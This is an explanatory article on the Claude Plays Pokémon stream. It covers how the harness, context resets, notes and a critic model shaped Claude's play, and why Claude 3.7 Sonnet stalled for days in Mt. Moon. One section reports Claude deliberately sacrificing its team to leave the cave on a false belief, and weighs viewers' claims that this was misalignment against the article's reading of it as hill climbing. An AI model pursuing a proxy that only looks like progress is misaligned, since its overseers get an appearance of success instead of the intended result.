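# Claude Plays Pokémon: how a language model kept its memory across context resets

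## What is Claude Plays Pokémon, and why did the player need notes?

Claude Plays Pokémon is a channel on the live-streaming site Twitch where Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, plays *Pokémon Red*. The Nintendo game came out in Japan in 1996 and in the rest of the world in 1998, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI has been continously playing Pokémon Red for over a month*. The channel opened in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic has since restarted the game with newer versions of the model. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 became the first version to finish the game, according to the viewers' account *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026).

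Children finish this game, and an average player needs about 26 hours. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (Bradshaw, 2025) takes that figure from a website where players enter their own times, so it leaves out people who gave up. Claude's runs lasted weeks and sometimes months. In that time the model received far more images and wrote far more text than it could take into account at once. The software around it therefore repeatedly deleted the older history, and the model continued from a summary and from notes it had written earlier. Its play came to depend partly on the quality of those notes, but it is harder to say how much, because Claude also had trouble seeing the screen and planning.

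### A side project about long tasks

David Hershey, who built the system, works at Anthropic with companies that use Claude in their products. By mid-2024 many of them were building agents, programs in which a model takes an action, receives the result and chooses the next action without a person directing each move. Hershey wanted to practise building agents himself, and in MLOps Community's podcast interview *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025) he recalls choosing the most enjoyable way he could think of to do it. A colleague had already connected Claude to the game as a small test, and Hershey took up the idea in June 2024. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* names another inspiration, Twitch Plays Pokémon, the 2014 experiment in which more than a million people steered a single game by typing commands into a chat room.

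He also had a professional reason. He told Engadget that he wanted to understand how Claude copes when it has to work "over a very long period of time". Most tests of language models consist of a question, an answer and a mark. Ten hours of continuous work are much harder to mark, since somebody has to decide how good the work was. Progress in Pokémon is easier to judge, because the player has either beaten the next opponent by then or not. Inside Anthropic, the game became a rough measure of how long a model could stay coherent while it took in new information and changed its plans.

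The game is a rough measure because it shows how far a model got but not whether poor vision, poor planning or poor notes stopped it.

Hershey deliberately gave the model little help. He told Engadget that he could have programmed a route through the game, but that would only have tested whether Claude follows instructions, which he already knew it did well. He also told MLOps Community in March 2025 that Anthropic had not trained Claude on the game. Other developers gave their models more support. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had stronger aids, finished the sister game *Pokémon Blue* in May 2025, a year before Claude finished *Red*.

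Before the stream, Hershey tested each new model in private and posted clips of the results to his colleagues. Claude 3.0 Sonnet never left the house where the story begins, according to Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, left the house and wandered around. Finding Professor Oak, the character who gives the player a first Pokémon, was notable progress and took Hershey many hours of adjustment. An upgraded 3.5 Sonnet followed in October 2024. It got its first Pokémon but stopped making progress in Viridian Forest, the game's first maze, according to the headset maker Vive's description of Anthropic's chart of the tests. Hershey considered going public at that point but decided against it because the show would have been over in about twelve hours.

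Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first model worth watching. In Anthropic's tests it won three of the game's eight badges in about 35,000 decisions. Anthropic did not report how many attempts it took to get that result. In the week of the launch, Hershey told The Information that he did not expect the model to finish the game. By then it had already spent at least a day in Mt. Moon, an early cave.

### Why the model needs notes

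A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts and which then stay fixed. Playing Pokémon does not change them, so even after ten thousand moves the model has not stored any events from the game in its weights or become more skilled at playing.

Claude's weights contain facts from its training text, and the internet has a lot of text about Pokémon, so Claude can name every gym leader in the game and the order in which a player has to beat them. But it can't know from its training whether it beat one of them an hour ago.

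The model also keeps no record of earlier calls. In each call, software sends it an input and it produces an output. This is easy to miss in an ordinary chat because the software resends the whole conversation with every new message. Claude Plays Pokémon uses the same method, so whatever the model seems to remember about the game is text or an image that a program has put back into its input.

That program, called the harness, sends the model screenshots, carries out its button presses and manages its history and notes. *Claude Plays Pokemon*, a viewer's technical write-up of the first stream, describes the harness as running in a loop. It combines the instructions, the stored notes and the recent history into an input and calls the model. Claude reasons about the situation and chooses an action. The harness carries out the action in the game, returns a new screenshot and some data read directly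 from the game's memory, checks whether the history has grown too long, saves everything and starts over.

In each pass through this loop, called a step, the model reads its input, reasons and acts. Some viewers and Anthropic call a step an "action." A step can include several button presses, often preceded by several paragraphs of reasoning. Bradshaw counted roughly 12,000 steps in the first 48 hours of one run, or about 250 an hour.

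The history grows at every step, but the model can process only a limited amount of text and images at one time. This limit is called the context window, and it is measured in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Images use up tokens too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's context window held 200,000 tokens, or about 150,000 words, the length of a long novel.

A context window that holds a long novel is small for this game. Three days after the stream opened, the step counter had reached 16,884, Hershey told MLOps Community. If the harness had tried to keep every step in the window, each would have had fewer than twelve tokens, or about nine words, for its screenshot and reasoning. A bigger window would only have delayed the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 later passed 230,000 steps in one run, and even a window ten times as large would have left about nine tokens for each.

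So the harness clears the conversation history at intervals, in what is called a context reset. The model then continues from a summary it has just written and from the notes it has stored through a tool. It loses everything else, such as which corridor it walked down twenty minutes ago, which wall it has already tried, or why it was heading north. The new screenshot shows where the player is standing, but not how he got there or what he has ruled out.

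### The game and its places

In *Pokémon Red*, the player guides a boy through a country of towns, roads and caves, seen from above and laid out in square tiles. The boy catches creatures called Pokémon and trains them in turn-based battles against other Pokémon. Eight towns have a gym, and the player earns a badge by defeating each gym's leader. The player needs all eight badges to reach the final battles. Fighting is easier for a language model than finding the way, because the game presents battles largely as text and menus. Caves and buildings are mazes, and obstacles block the road until the player has found a particular object, spoken to a particular person or taught a Pokémon an ability such as cutting down a small tree, crossing water or pushing a boulder. The game seldom indicates which of these is missing, so a player who overlooks a conversation in one town may find the way blocked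 in the next without knowing why.

The places that matter for Claude's runs come in roughly this order:

1. Viridian Forest, a small maze of trees before the first gym.
2. Mt. Moon, a cave on several levels, joined by ladders, between the first gym and the second.
3. Cerulean City, the town of the second gym. The story does not go on until the player has visited a man called Bill, who lives outside it.
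4. Erika's Gym, the fourth, in Celadon City. A small tree blocks the way to it, and a Pokémon has to cut it down.
5. The Team Rocket Hideout, a criminal gang's basement in the same city, where arrows on the floor send the player sliding.
6. Silph Co., an office tower with locked doors. The key card for them lies on the floor in an out-of-the-way part of the building.
7. The Safari Zone, a park that puts the player out after a fixed number of paces. It holds what he needs to cross water and, by way of a trade, to push boulders.
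8. The Cinnabar Mansion, a ruined house in which each switch opens some barriers and closes others.
9. Victory Road, the last cave, where the player has to push boulders onto switches in the floor.
10. The Elite Four, four opponents in a row, with the champion after them.

Vermilion City, which has the third gym, and Lavender Town lie between Cerulean and Celadon. The middle of the game doesn't have a strict order. Opus 4.5, for instance, gave up on Erika's Gym for a while, cleared the Team Rocket Hideout and then came back.

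### The public runs

Nobody has published a complete, dated log of the stream. The available records come mostly from viewers who kept counts and wrote them up, and nearly every entry is based on one run or a few, with no control. Hershey also changed the harness between models, and sometimes during a model's time on the stream, so a better result may not mean a better model. Step counts are also hard to compare across models, because the later harness let Opus 4.7 put more button presses into one step.

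The 2025 runs are the least well documented. By 7 March 2025, Bradshaw counted three runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet: one that was little more than a trial, a second that won two badges and reached Vermilion City before it ended at 35,000 steps, and a third that was stuck in Mt. Moon at the time. The numbering is unsettled, since a commenter under the same post leaves out the trial and calls the other two the first and the second. According to the resolution of a prediction market, *What will happen during the fourth run of Claude Plays Pokemon?*, Claude reached Lavender Town within 55,000 steps. That run was under way around 22 May 2025, the week Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, so the player could have been either Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Opus 4.

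iPhone in Canada's *Anthropic’s Claude 4 AI Plays Pokémon Red Solo for 24 Hours* (2025), citing WIRED, reported that Opus 4 played for 24 hours without help. But Hershey told a reporter at the launch that the model had won three badges, the same number as 3.7 Sonnet. Viewers saw Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 get no further in the story either, though these models reached the sticking point sooner. Viewers place that point in Celadon City, at Erika's Gym and the Team Rocket Hideout. If viewers are right that there had been no advance since 3.7 Sonnet, one of 3.7 Sonnet's later runs must have got about that far too, but no dated account of such a run has turned up.

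The records are better from Opus 4.5 onward. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow-up*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reports that the model had reached 48,000 steps two weeks after its release in late November 2025, so the run must have begun almost immediately. When the post ends, the model is in Victory Road with all eight badges, at 230,000 steps. Hershey restarted the game when Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. The main source for what followed is *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, which an unnamed viewer wrote and Julian Bradshaw edited. The viewer admits to not having followed the 4.6 run closely, and the account gives no starting date for the Opus 4.7 run. The essay *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) confirms the month Opus 4.7 finished and reports that its run took about 112,000 steps.

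| Model | Public play | Furthest point | Steps on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | From February 2025, several runs; end date uncertain | Vermilion City with two badges in the best-documented run; probably Celadon City later | 35,000 in the documented run |
| Claude Opus 4 | From May 2025; end date not recorded | Celadon City | No reliable total |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 | Between May and November 2025; separate dates not recorded | No further than Celadon City | No reliable total |
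| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late November 2025 to February 2026 | Victory Road, eight badges | At least 230,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | From February 2026; end date not recorded | Victory Road | About 30,000 to get there, then months inside |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Start not recorded; finished in May 2026 | End of the game | About 112,000 |

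## How did information survive a context reset?

Claude kept only text across a context reset, namely the summary it had just written and its stored notes, known as the knowledge base. It lost its screenshots. The reset did not affect the game, so the character still stood on the same tile with the same items, and trainers Claude had already beaten stayed defeated. But Claude could learn much of this only by walking up to things and trying them.

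The best-documented version of the system is the one Claude 3.7 Sonnet used in late February 2025, in the run that ended at 35,000 steps.

### What Claude read at each step

At every step the harness put together a prompt, the full input for one call to the model. The viewer's technical write-up of the first stream lists its parts. The tool definitions described what the model could do and how to request it. The system prompt held Hershey's standing instructions, which stayed the same throughout the game. Then came the knowledge base, the latest summary, and the recent history, which listed Claude's tool calls and their results, including screenshots. The write-up does not mention Claude's reasoning as part of that history, so the reasoning that viewers read on the stream may have dropped out of the prompt well before a reset.

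The stream never showed the system prompt, but Anthropic described it as mostly tips for using the tools, plus a few reminders. One was that Claude should not trust its own knowledge and should use the knowledge base. Claude therefore had reason to give its notes a good deal of weight, even when they conflicted with what it knew about the game from training.

Hershey discussed the sizes of these parts in a podcast interview, Latent Space's *How Claude 3.7 Plays Pokémon* (2025). According to a machine-written summary of the interview, Summify's *How Claude Plays Pokémon was made*, the system prompt was about 1,000 tokens, the knowledge base at most 8,000, the history 30 messages and the whole prompt up to about 100,000 tokens. Machine summaries can get numbers wrong, though Hershey also mentioned a limit of 30 in a different interview. It is fairly certain that the figures date from the first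 days of the stream, because Latent Space published the episode on 4 March 2025 with a remark that Claude had got out of Mt. Moon since the recording.

Just before a reset, most of what Claude was reading was about to disappear. The system prompt and a full knowledge base, which both survived resets, together took up 9,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the largest prompts. The other 91,000 or so went to the tool definitions, the old summary and, above all, the recent history.

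| Part of the prompt | Where it came from | What a context reset did to it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions and system prompt | Hershey | Nothing |
| Knowledge base | Claude, through a tool | Nothing, until Claude edited it |
| Summary | Claude, at the previous reset | A new summary took its place |
| Recent tool calls, replies and screenshots | Claude, the harness and the game | The harness deleted them |
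| Text about the current state of the game | The game's memory | Old copies went; a fresh one came with the next button press |

Eight thousand tokens, or about 6,000 words, had to hold everything Claude wanted to keep word for word from a run of roughly 140 hours.

### Three tools and some help from the game's memory

Claude acted through three tools. The first controlled the emulator, a program that imitates the Game Boy. Claude sent it a list of button presses, with optional pauses, and got a screenshot back after the list had run. Hershey had to explain in the system prompt that Claude sees nothing between presses. Without that explanation, Claude would plan to press A many times and stop when a conversation ended. It could not stop partway through a list, so it sometimes started the same conversation again by accident.

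The second tool, the navigator, made up for Claude's poor vision. Claude gave the coordinates of a spot on the current screen, and the tool worked out which tiles the character could walk on, found the shortest path and pressed the direction buttons. If there was no path, it returned an error message. Hershey told MLOps Community that the navigator was the only real simplification he had made. It worked only within the current screen, so Claude had to make longer journeys one screen at a time, and the tool kept no map of the screens it had already crossed.

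The third tool let Claude add, change or delete a section of the knowledge base. Claude named the section, supplied the text and received a confirmation. No person or program checked whether the text was true before the tool stored it. The text then appeared in the prompt at every step, so Claude did not have to look it up or remember that the note existed. When Hershey relaunched the stream with Claude 4 that May, he explained to developers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had called only one tool at a time. With that model, the character therefore stood still during any step that updated the notes.

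With each screenshot, Claude received text that the harness had read from the game's RAM. It gave the character's location, coordinates, money, badges and bag contents, and each Pokémon's level, remaining health and moves. Marks on the screenshot showed where the character could walk. Hershey also released a stripped-down starter version of *Claude Plays Pokemon* for people who wanted to try this themselves. It has the same basic parts, which are an emulator, a function that reads the game's state from memory, and button presses through tool calls.

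The state text greatly reduced what Claude had to remember. After a reset, Claude did not need a note to know that it was in Cerulean City with one badge and a Pikachu in bad shape. But the text lacked a history. The write-up's list of its contents does not include which people Claude had talked to, which doors it had tried or which errand would advance the story. Claude had to rely on its own writing for that information.

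### How often the harness reset

Accounts differ on what triggered a reset. According to an Ars Technica article quoted at length in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *AI can't beat Pokémon*, the process started when the growing knowledge base filled the 200,000-token context window. That cannot be right, because the knowledge base was capped at 8,000 tokens. According to the write-up, the trigger was a maximum number of turns in the conversation. Hershey's description to MLOps Community agrees with this. He said Claude took 30 actions, summarized them and then repeated the cycle, which he compared to an accordion.

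So the harness reset on a count, well before the window was full. In ordinary chat, the same procedure usually happens later. Anthropic's *parametric memory and context* calls it compaction and describes an app that asks Claude for a summary when the window nears its limit, then replaces the conversation with that summary. In the Pokémon harness, the largest prompts filled about half the window. Cost is a plausible reason for stopping there, since the model rereads the entire prompt at every step. If prompts grew evenly from about 10,000 tokens after a reset to 100,000 before the next, Claude would have read some 1.9 billion tokens over 35,000 steps, nearly all of them many times over. This total is calculated from the reported sizes and is an upper estimate, because not every prompt grew that large. Summify mentions that extensive experiments with the system could cost thousands of dollars.

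At one reset every 30 steps, a run of 35,000 steps contains about 1,170 resets. At the pace of 250 steps an hour that Bradshaw observed in the next run, that means one roughly every seven minutes. The true number could be twice as high, because Hershey gave the interval as 30 actions but Summify gives it as 30 *messages*. If the harness counted Claude's tool call and the reply to it as two messages, a reset came every 15 steps, which would make about 2,330 resets, or one every three and a half minutes. Nobody has published a count from the stream that would show which figure is right.

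By either figure, resets were frequent. A player could easily go through several while crossing a cave, and would go through hundreds during a long stall.

### The summary and the critic

When the count reached the limit, the harness prompted Claude to write a detailed summary of recent progress. According to the write-up, this covered discoveries, battles, changes in the team and current objectives. The harness then cleared the conversation and started a new one with the summary as Claude's first message. The summary therefore appeared to Claude as something it had already said, and Claude had nothing left to check it against. Play resumed with Claude's next action, which returned a new screenshot.

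The summary covered more than the last 30 steps, because the previous summary was still in the prompt while Claude wrote the new one. An old fact could survive as long as Claude kept copying it, but Claude rewrote the summary each time and had to decide what to leave out. If, for illustration, each new summary had a 95 percent chance of keeping a given detail, that detail would have about a 36 percent chance of surviving twenty resets, or less than two and a half hours of play. Copying everything would have prevented this loss, but Hershey told MLOps Community that a summary becomes bloated if it has to hold everything. He added the knowledge base for information that Claude needed over longer periods, and said he was not sure this was the best way to manage it.

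The two records therefore failed differently. A detail in the summary tended to be lost, because it lasted only as long as Claude thought it worth repeating. A line in the knowledge base stayed the same until Claude changed it. This worked well for facts that do not change, such as the position of a door or Hershey's example of one type of Pokémon being strong against another. It worked less well for temporary facts, because a line could remain after it stopped being true.

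After each summary, a second language model, which Bradshaw identifies as another Claude, checked the knowledge base for contradictions, outdated entries and missing details. This critic sent its comments to the player rather than correcting the notes itself, and the player then decided whether to use steps on the edits. One viewer thought the critic was also instructed to break up loops, in which Claude repeated the same few actions, and it pointed out such a loop at least once.

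Someone reading the notes can spot two lines that disagree, or a plan that refers to a town the player has already left, but will find it much harder to spot a false line that fits with everything around it. The accounts of the 2025 harness describe the critic as reviewing the notes and do not mention that it received screenshots. Without them, it could not have compared a note with the game. In a later run, the critic endorsed a serious error Claude had made.

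### The Pokémon Center in Cerulean City

The write-up reproduces one knowledge-base entry in full. Claude wrote it after coming through Mt. Moon and reaching Cerulean City. Its team was hurt, so it wanted a Pokémon Center, a building where the player can heal his Pokémon for free. In the "current_status" section, it recorded that it was standing at coordinates (21, 26), directly in front of the Center's entrance. Claude also noted that the building was between columns 18 and 23 and had a blue roof.

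There was no Pokémon Center there. Claude was standing in front of an ordinary house.

The rest of the entry runs to about 210 words. It lists the health of three Pokémon and the character's money, $1,839, which the state text already supplied and which would be out of date after the next battle or purchase. It also records an item that Claude had found on the road and the position of a shop with a sign reading "MART". The plan is to heal first, then look for the gym, a bridge out of the city and any Team Rocket activity. Finally, the entry gives the location of a bike shop and notes in brackets that Claude had at first confused it with the Pokémon Center. Claude had therefore mistaken two buildings for the Center, and the entry corrects the first mistake but still contains the second.

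In the actual run, Claude tried to enter the building, nothing happened, and within a few steps it worked out that the building was something else. But the harness reset the context about every 30 steps, so it was quite possible for a reset to come just after Claude wrote the entry, before it discovered the error.

The entry would have survived word for word. After the next button press, the state text would have confirmed the coordinates, which were correct, and the new screenshot would have shown a building with a door, so both would have seemed to support the note. The earlier screenshots would have been lost, so Claude could not have compared this building with the bike shop or looked again at whatever had made it think of a Pokémon Center. Any failed attempts at other doors would also have been lost, unless Claude had happened to mention them in the summary. The entry describes the colour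 of the roof but doesn't say that this was why Claude took the building for the Center, or how sure it was. Claude could not have told from the entry whether it had guessed from a blurry picture or confirmed the fact by walking through the door.

Claude could still have found the mistake after such a reset, by trying the door as it did in the real run. A reset would have been less convenient just after the failed attempt, before Claude had corrected its notes. The summary might then have mentioned that the door did not work, while the knowledge base still called the building a Pokémon Center. Claude could have concluded that it was standing one tile too far to the left, that the building was a house, or that the game was broken. Bradshaw heard that last complaint from Claude repeatedly in the same run.

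Correcting the entry would also have required edits in all four places where it expresses the false belief: the line on Claude's current activity, the list of buildings, the notes on navigation and the plan to go inside. With all four unchanged, the critic would have read an internally consistent entry.

Such entries also took up a lot of space. At 210 words each, about 28 of them would have filled the knowledge base. Much of this one described Claude's situation at that moment, though the knowledge base was meant for long-term information, and Claude would soon have to delete or rewrite it to make room. Each time Claude rewrote an entry, it risked dropping something useful or recording a guess as fact.

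### From one set of sections to many files

Viewers have described the knowledge base in two incompatible ways, probably because it differed between runs. The technical write-up describes a dictionary, a structure in which each piece of text has a label, with four labels: current status, game progress, current objectives and inventory. Another viewer describes any number of text files, which Claude could create, open and close as it liked.

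The set of four labels could change even in the first version. When the stream was three days old, Hershey told MLOps Community that Claude fully controlled the contents and could add sections. The write-up also lists adding and deleting among the tool's operations, so the four labels are probably the sections that existed when its author was watching. Two of them partly overlapped with the state text.

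Bradshaw quotes a friend who watched the stream closely and reports that the run after the one that ended at 35,000 steps had a whole new memory system, with short-term and long-term text files that Claude could edit, store and archive. The viewer who describes the files was writing about this later run. The run was about two days old when Bradshaw posted on 7 March 2025, so Hershey must have made the change in the first days of March, after the Latent Space interview. The 8,000-token limit belonged to the older system and may not have applied to the files in the same way.

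Under the new arrangement, Claude usually kept separate files for its overall strategy, its progress, its goals and what it had learned about the area it was exploring. When it entered a town's Pokémon Center for the first time, for example, it might open the file on that town and add the building's coordinates. After finishing Mt. Moon, it could close the Mt. Moon files and open those for Cerulean City. This eased the shortage of space, because a detailed description of a cave no longer had to stay in every prompt for the rest of the game.

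Storing notes in files also created a new way to lose information. With the dictionary, Claude saw everything that had survived a reset at its next step. A file could survive but go unused because Claude had closed it and didn't reopen it. Claude now had to judge which notes it needed from a summary and a few open files, without having read the others. Files also made it easy to discard a lot at once. If Claude believed it was done with a place, it could archive or delete all its notes about that place, even if it would need them later.

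Bradshaw's friend thought that the files gave Claude a pretty good memory and improved its navigation, but complained that Claude would wrongly decide it had reached a goal and delete the files about it. This is one viewer's impression of two runs. The runs also differed in many other ways because Claude makes different choices each time it plays, and nobody compared the old and new systems from the same point in the game.

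Neither system stored pictures. Claude could describe a blue roof or a ladder in the corner of a cave in its notes, but only in words, and it often misread the screen it was describing. The essay *on getting unstuck* mentions that a later version of the harness let Claude save a screenshot to look at again.

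## Why did Claude 3.7 Sonnet spend days in Mt. Moon?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck in Mt. Moon at least three times in the spring of 2025, twice for about three days. It kept forgetting which parts of the cave it had already tried. But it also went back to places it had ruled out in its notes, and for part of the second stall it wasn't trying to cross the cave because it believed it had already crossed it.

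The player enters Mt. Moon in the west and has to leave in the east, near Cerulean City. Several ladders lead down from the entrance floor, but the floor below is divided into separate passages, so where the player can go next depends on which ladder they take. Only one ladder leads to the exit, by way of the lowest floor and another ladder back up. Bradshaw saw Claude repeatedly choose a dead-end route over the longer one that led out, because the dead end was closer.

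### How long the stalls lasted

Viewers give 78, 69 and about 68 hours for the time in the cave. These figures belong to two different crossings.

Bradshaw gives the figure of 78 hours for the run that ended at 35,000 steps. Landymore, in *One of the World's Most Advanced AI Agents Is Completely Stuck*, reports that Claude took nearly 80 hours to find the ladder it needed. The technical write-up *Claude Plays Pokemon* also gives 78 hours, but this is probably not a separate count, because that passage closely follows Bradshaw's post.

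In the next run, Claude got out of Mt. Moon after about 68 hours, according to Bradshaw. A commenter called gilch gives 69 hours for its arrival in Cerulean City, a short walk from the cave. Bradshaw calls this the third run and the previous one the second, while MrCheeze, the commenter who leaves out the early trial, calls them the second and first.

At the pace viewers observed, the first crossing took roughly 18,000 to 20,000 steps, more than half of the run. Claude's context reset every 30 steps, so it went through over 600 resets before it found the way out.

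Hershey had given Claude a new memory system between the two runs, and the second crossing was ten hours shorter, but that is no evidence that the new system helped. Bradshaw (2025) notes in a later post, *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, that the time Claude needed for Mt. Moon varied wildly depending on how it happened to wander. He thought a proper comparison would need at least ten complete playthroughs, which might take a year.

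The third stall came later, apparently in the same run as the second. More than a month after the stream opened, Tom's Guide found Claude in Mt. Moon again, with Pokémon at levels of up to 39. The wild Pokémon there are around level 10, so a weak team was not what kept Claude there. According to *Research Notes* (2025), by an anonymous experimenter who had also watched the stream, Claude would enter the cave that April, get stuck, use a Pokémon called Diglett to dig the party back out to the start, and go in again. It had done this more than a hundred times.

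By then the run had reached about 215,000 steps, and Claude had been stuck since about step 118,000, some 500 hours earlier. Nobody recorded how much of that time it spent in the cave. To advance the story, Claude had to cut down a small tree elsewhere, and the experimenter believed that it could not tell this tree from the ordinary ones around it. If so, Claude would still have been stuck after crossing Mt. Moon again.

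### Thirty steps are not enough for a lap

Walking through the cave takes many steps. The navigator can only reach tiles on the current screen, which shows ten tiles by nine with the character near the middle, so each call moves him at most about five tiles. The entrance floor is forty tiles wide. Crossing it would take eight calls in a straight line, and the passages wind around rock. Wild bats called Zubat interrupt him every few tiles, and each encounter adds at least one step even if Claude runs away. In the reasoning that Engadget quotes, Claude plans to flee from a Zubat "to conserve resources."

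Claude could easily take thirty steps to go down a ladder, follow a passage to a dead end and come back. MrCheeze thought Claude's short-term memory was far too short to cover one lap of the cave.

As a result, Claude kept returning to the same dead ends. It would pick a ladder, explore below, find nothing and return. By then the harness had deleted the screenshots and actions from the start of the trip. If neither the summary nor the notes recorded that the ladder led to a dead end, it looked like an option Claude hadn't tried yet, so it was reasonable for Claude to pick it again. Claude made the same mistake with trainers, walking up to ones it had already beaten and trying to talk to them.

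Before Claude had spent a full day in the cave, a viewer complained on Hacker News that it kept forgetting where it had been. Someone replied that the frequent resets left it with very poor visual memory. Hershey similarly told Ars Technica, in the article that Guild of Scientific Troubadours quotes, that Claude had trouble keeping "a great sense of what it's tried so far."

But Claude had a tool for recording this kind of information. The state text gave it the floor and coordinates, so it could have noted each ladder and where it led. *Research Notes* suggests why models often fail to do this. A model that remembers only the last few minutes can't tell how long a problem has taken. When it finally solves one, it doesn't realise that the solution took three days, so it has no particular reason to save it.

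That would help explain the third stall, since Claude had already found the exit once in that run. It could also have deleted the route later, or left it in a file it didn't reopen. Nobody has published the notes from that period.

### What the notes did to exploration

Claude wrote down some of its failures. At one point it noted that it had "THOROUGHLY confirmed" there was no passage through the eastern barrier, a wall inside the cave. But according to MrCheeze, Claude tried the wall again every time it saw it.

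The resets can't be the whole explanation, because this fact survived them. MrCheeze blamed Claude's temperament. A person who has walked into the same wall twenty times gets bored or angry and goes somewhere else, but Claude never became impatient. It kept trying the wall because Cerulean City lay to the east.

Claude had reason to check a note like that, because it often misread the screen and had confidently written down false things before, such as the position of the Pokémon Center in Cerulean. A wrong note about a wall could have led Claude to rule out the only exit. Checking once or twice would have been sensible, but Claude needed to know how often it had already checked, and it couldn't work that out from thirty steps of history.

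MrCheeze also noticed that Claude preferred places that its notes mentioned often. He once saw it reach a second ladder on a floor, which it rarely did. Claude then decided to run back to the first ladder, which it had seen hundreds of times, to find out whether that one led anywhere.

Someone exploring a maze should go where he has been least, but Claude's notes led it back to the places it had visited most. The effect probably reinforced itself. Each time Claude visited the first ladder, it could write about it again, and each mention made the ladder seem more important the next time Claude read its notes. The second ladder might appear once in a summary and drop out a few resets later. This explanation is an inference from what MrCheeze saw, as nobody has compared the number of mentions with the number of visits.

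### The blackout strategy

The second crossing went wrong in a new way after about 25 hours, when Claude lost a battle and blacked out, meaning all its Pokémon had fainted. The game then sent it back to the last Pokémon Center it had visited, on Route 4 just outside the western entrance.

What followed was a chain of mistakes, each of which depended on the one before:

1. Claude woke up outside the cave and concluded that it had come out on the far side. It recorded Mt. Moon as finished and deleted its notes on the route through it.
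2. It knew that Route 4 leads to Cerulean City. This is true of the eastern half, which, as *The Pokemon Walkthrough Project* describes, connects Mt. Moon to the city. But the western half, where Claude was standing, is also called Route 4.
3. It therefore looked for a way to Cerulean that stayed outside the cave. There is none, and Claude spent long hours searching a blank rock wall for it.
4. Whenever it wandered into Mt. Moon again, it took this for a step backwards. It let all its Pokémon faint on purpose, so that the game would carry it out.
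5. It woke up at the same Pokémon Center, counted this as a success and went back to looking for the path.

The state text couldn't help Claude see its mistake, because it would have shown "Route 4" on either side of the mountain. The coordinates differed, but Claude could have used them to correct itself only if it had known where on the route the cave comes out. The critic, the second Claude that reviewed the notes, agreed that Claude had already passed Mt. Moon. Claude saved the plan in its own file and at one point had carried it out at least eight times in a row.

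It did this even when it was doing well. MrCheeze saw Claude make substantial progress towards the real exit and then black out deliberately.

Engadget lists the blackouts among Claude's "more novel solutions" and describes them as a way to escape from Mt. Moon. The blackouts did get Claude out of the cave, but on the side where it had entered. The essay *on getting unstuck* instead describes Claude as hoping that a blackout might take it somewhere other than a Pokémon Center. Claude's reasoning on the stream fits MrCheeze's version better. It correctly expected to return to the last Pokémon Center it had visited, but was mistaken about where that Pokémon Center was.

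Some viewers found it ominous that an AI system would repeatedly sacrifice its own team, and spoke of misalignment, meaning that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Justis Mills, a blogger who wrote about the strategy while Claude was still using it, rejected this in a comment under Bradshaw's post. He considered it ordinary hill climbing. A walker in thick fog who tries to reach the highest point by only stepping uphill will get stuck on top of the nearest hill, a local optimum, even if there is a mountain next to it. Blacking out was a local optimum for Claude because it reliably produced what looked like progress, while walking on through the cave looked like a retreat.

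The evidence favours Mills. Claude was still trying to reach Cerulean City, as it was supposed to, and sacrificing the team would have made sense if Claude really had got through the cave. If it had been pursuing some other goal, pointing out the loop should not have made it head for the city again.

Mills also expected that adding more aids to the harness would hurt about as often as it helped, unless the aids practically gave away the solution. The second crossing gives this some support, because Claude used the new system of files, which was meant to improve its memory, to discard the notes from 25 hours of exploration.

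### How Claude got out

MrCheeze thought there was basically no chance that Claude would question its belief, but that it might get lost in the cave and find the exit by accident. When Claude left, at about 68 hours, Bradshaw was amazed and could not explain how it got out.

According to another commenter, brambleboy, the critic correctly recognised that Claude was stuck in a loop, and Claude then went through the cave to Cerulean. This is one viewer's account, and nobody has published the critic's message.

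It is still plausible, even though the critic had earlier endorsed the false belief. The critic could detect the loop from Claude's repeated reports of the same blackout and the same search, but correcting the belief required knowing where the Pokémon Center was in relation to the cave. *Research Notes* reports both effects from a similar second model in a separate harness. Sometimes the second model was very helpful in getting the player out of a loop, but now and then it repeated one of the player's false beliefs. *Research Notes* concludes that it helped more than it hurt.

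The mistaken belief can account for at most 43 of the 68 hours, because that is how long Claude took to exit after the first blackout. Claude must have spent some of that time crossing the cave. The first crossing took 78 hours with no blackout strategy on record, so ordinary wandering was enough to keep Claude there for three days.

### What a better memory would have fixed

A reliable list of the ladders Claude had tried would have prevented many repeated trips. If the harness had kept copies of deleted files, Claude could have recovered its notes after the first blackout. A stored route to the exit would have helped even more on the third visit, when Claude would only have needed to follow it.

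Claude remembered its belief about Route 4, and a longer-lasting memory would have preserved that belief for longer. Only a record of the failed searches could have helped, and only if Claude had treated them as evidence against the belief. Its behavior at the eastern barrier gives little reason to expect that it would have. Claude Opus 4.5 was later better at noticing when it was in a loop, according to *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow-up*, but it still depended heavily on its notes.

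Claude also had trouble seeing the game screen, and notes couldn't fix that. Bradshaw watched it inch along solid walls, looking for exits where there couldn't be any. When it walked up to a trainer, it often failed to start a conversation and didn't understand why its button presses had no effect. These mistakes didn't come from forgetting, so Claude would have made them even on its first lap.

*Research Notes* describes the nearest thing to a test of better memory. It used the simplified harness that Hershey had released to the public and added a tool that let the model attach permanent labels to places on the map. The labels appeared on every later screenshot. This helped immediately, but only a little. For example, the model stopped forgetting that it had already seen the Pokémon Center. Occasionally it labelled a random piece of ground as an entrance, which could distract it for hundreds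 of steps.

He also had the harness colour the tiles Claude had already visited, to counter its habit of returning to familiar places. This helped only slightly, because Claude mostly went where it would have gone anyway. He never tried it in Mt. Moon, where he expected to need 50,000 steps, costing about $1,500.

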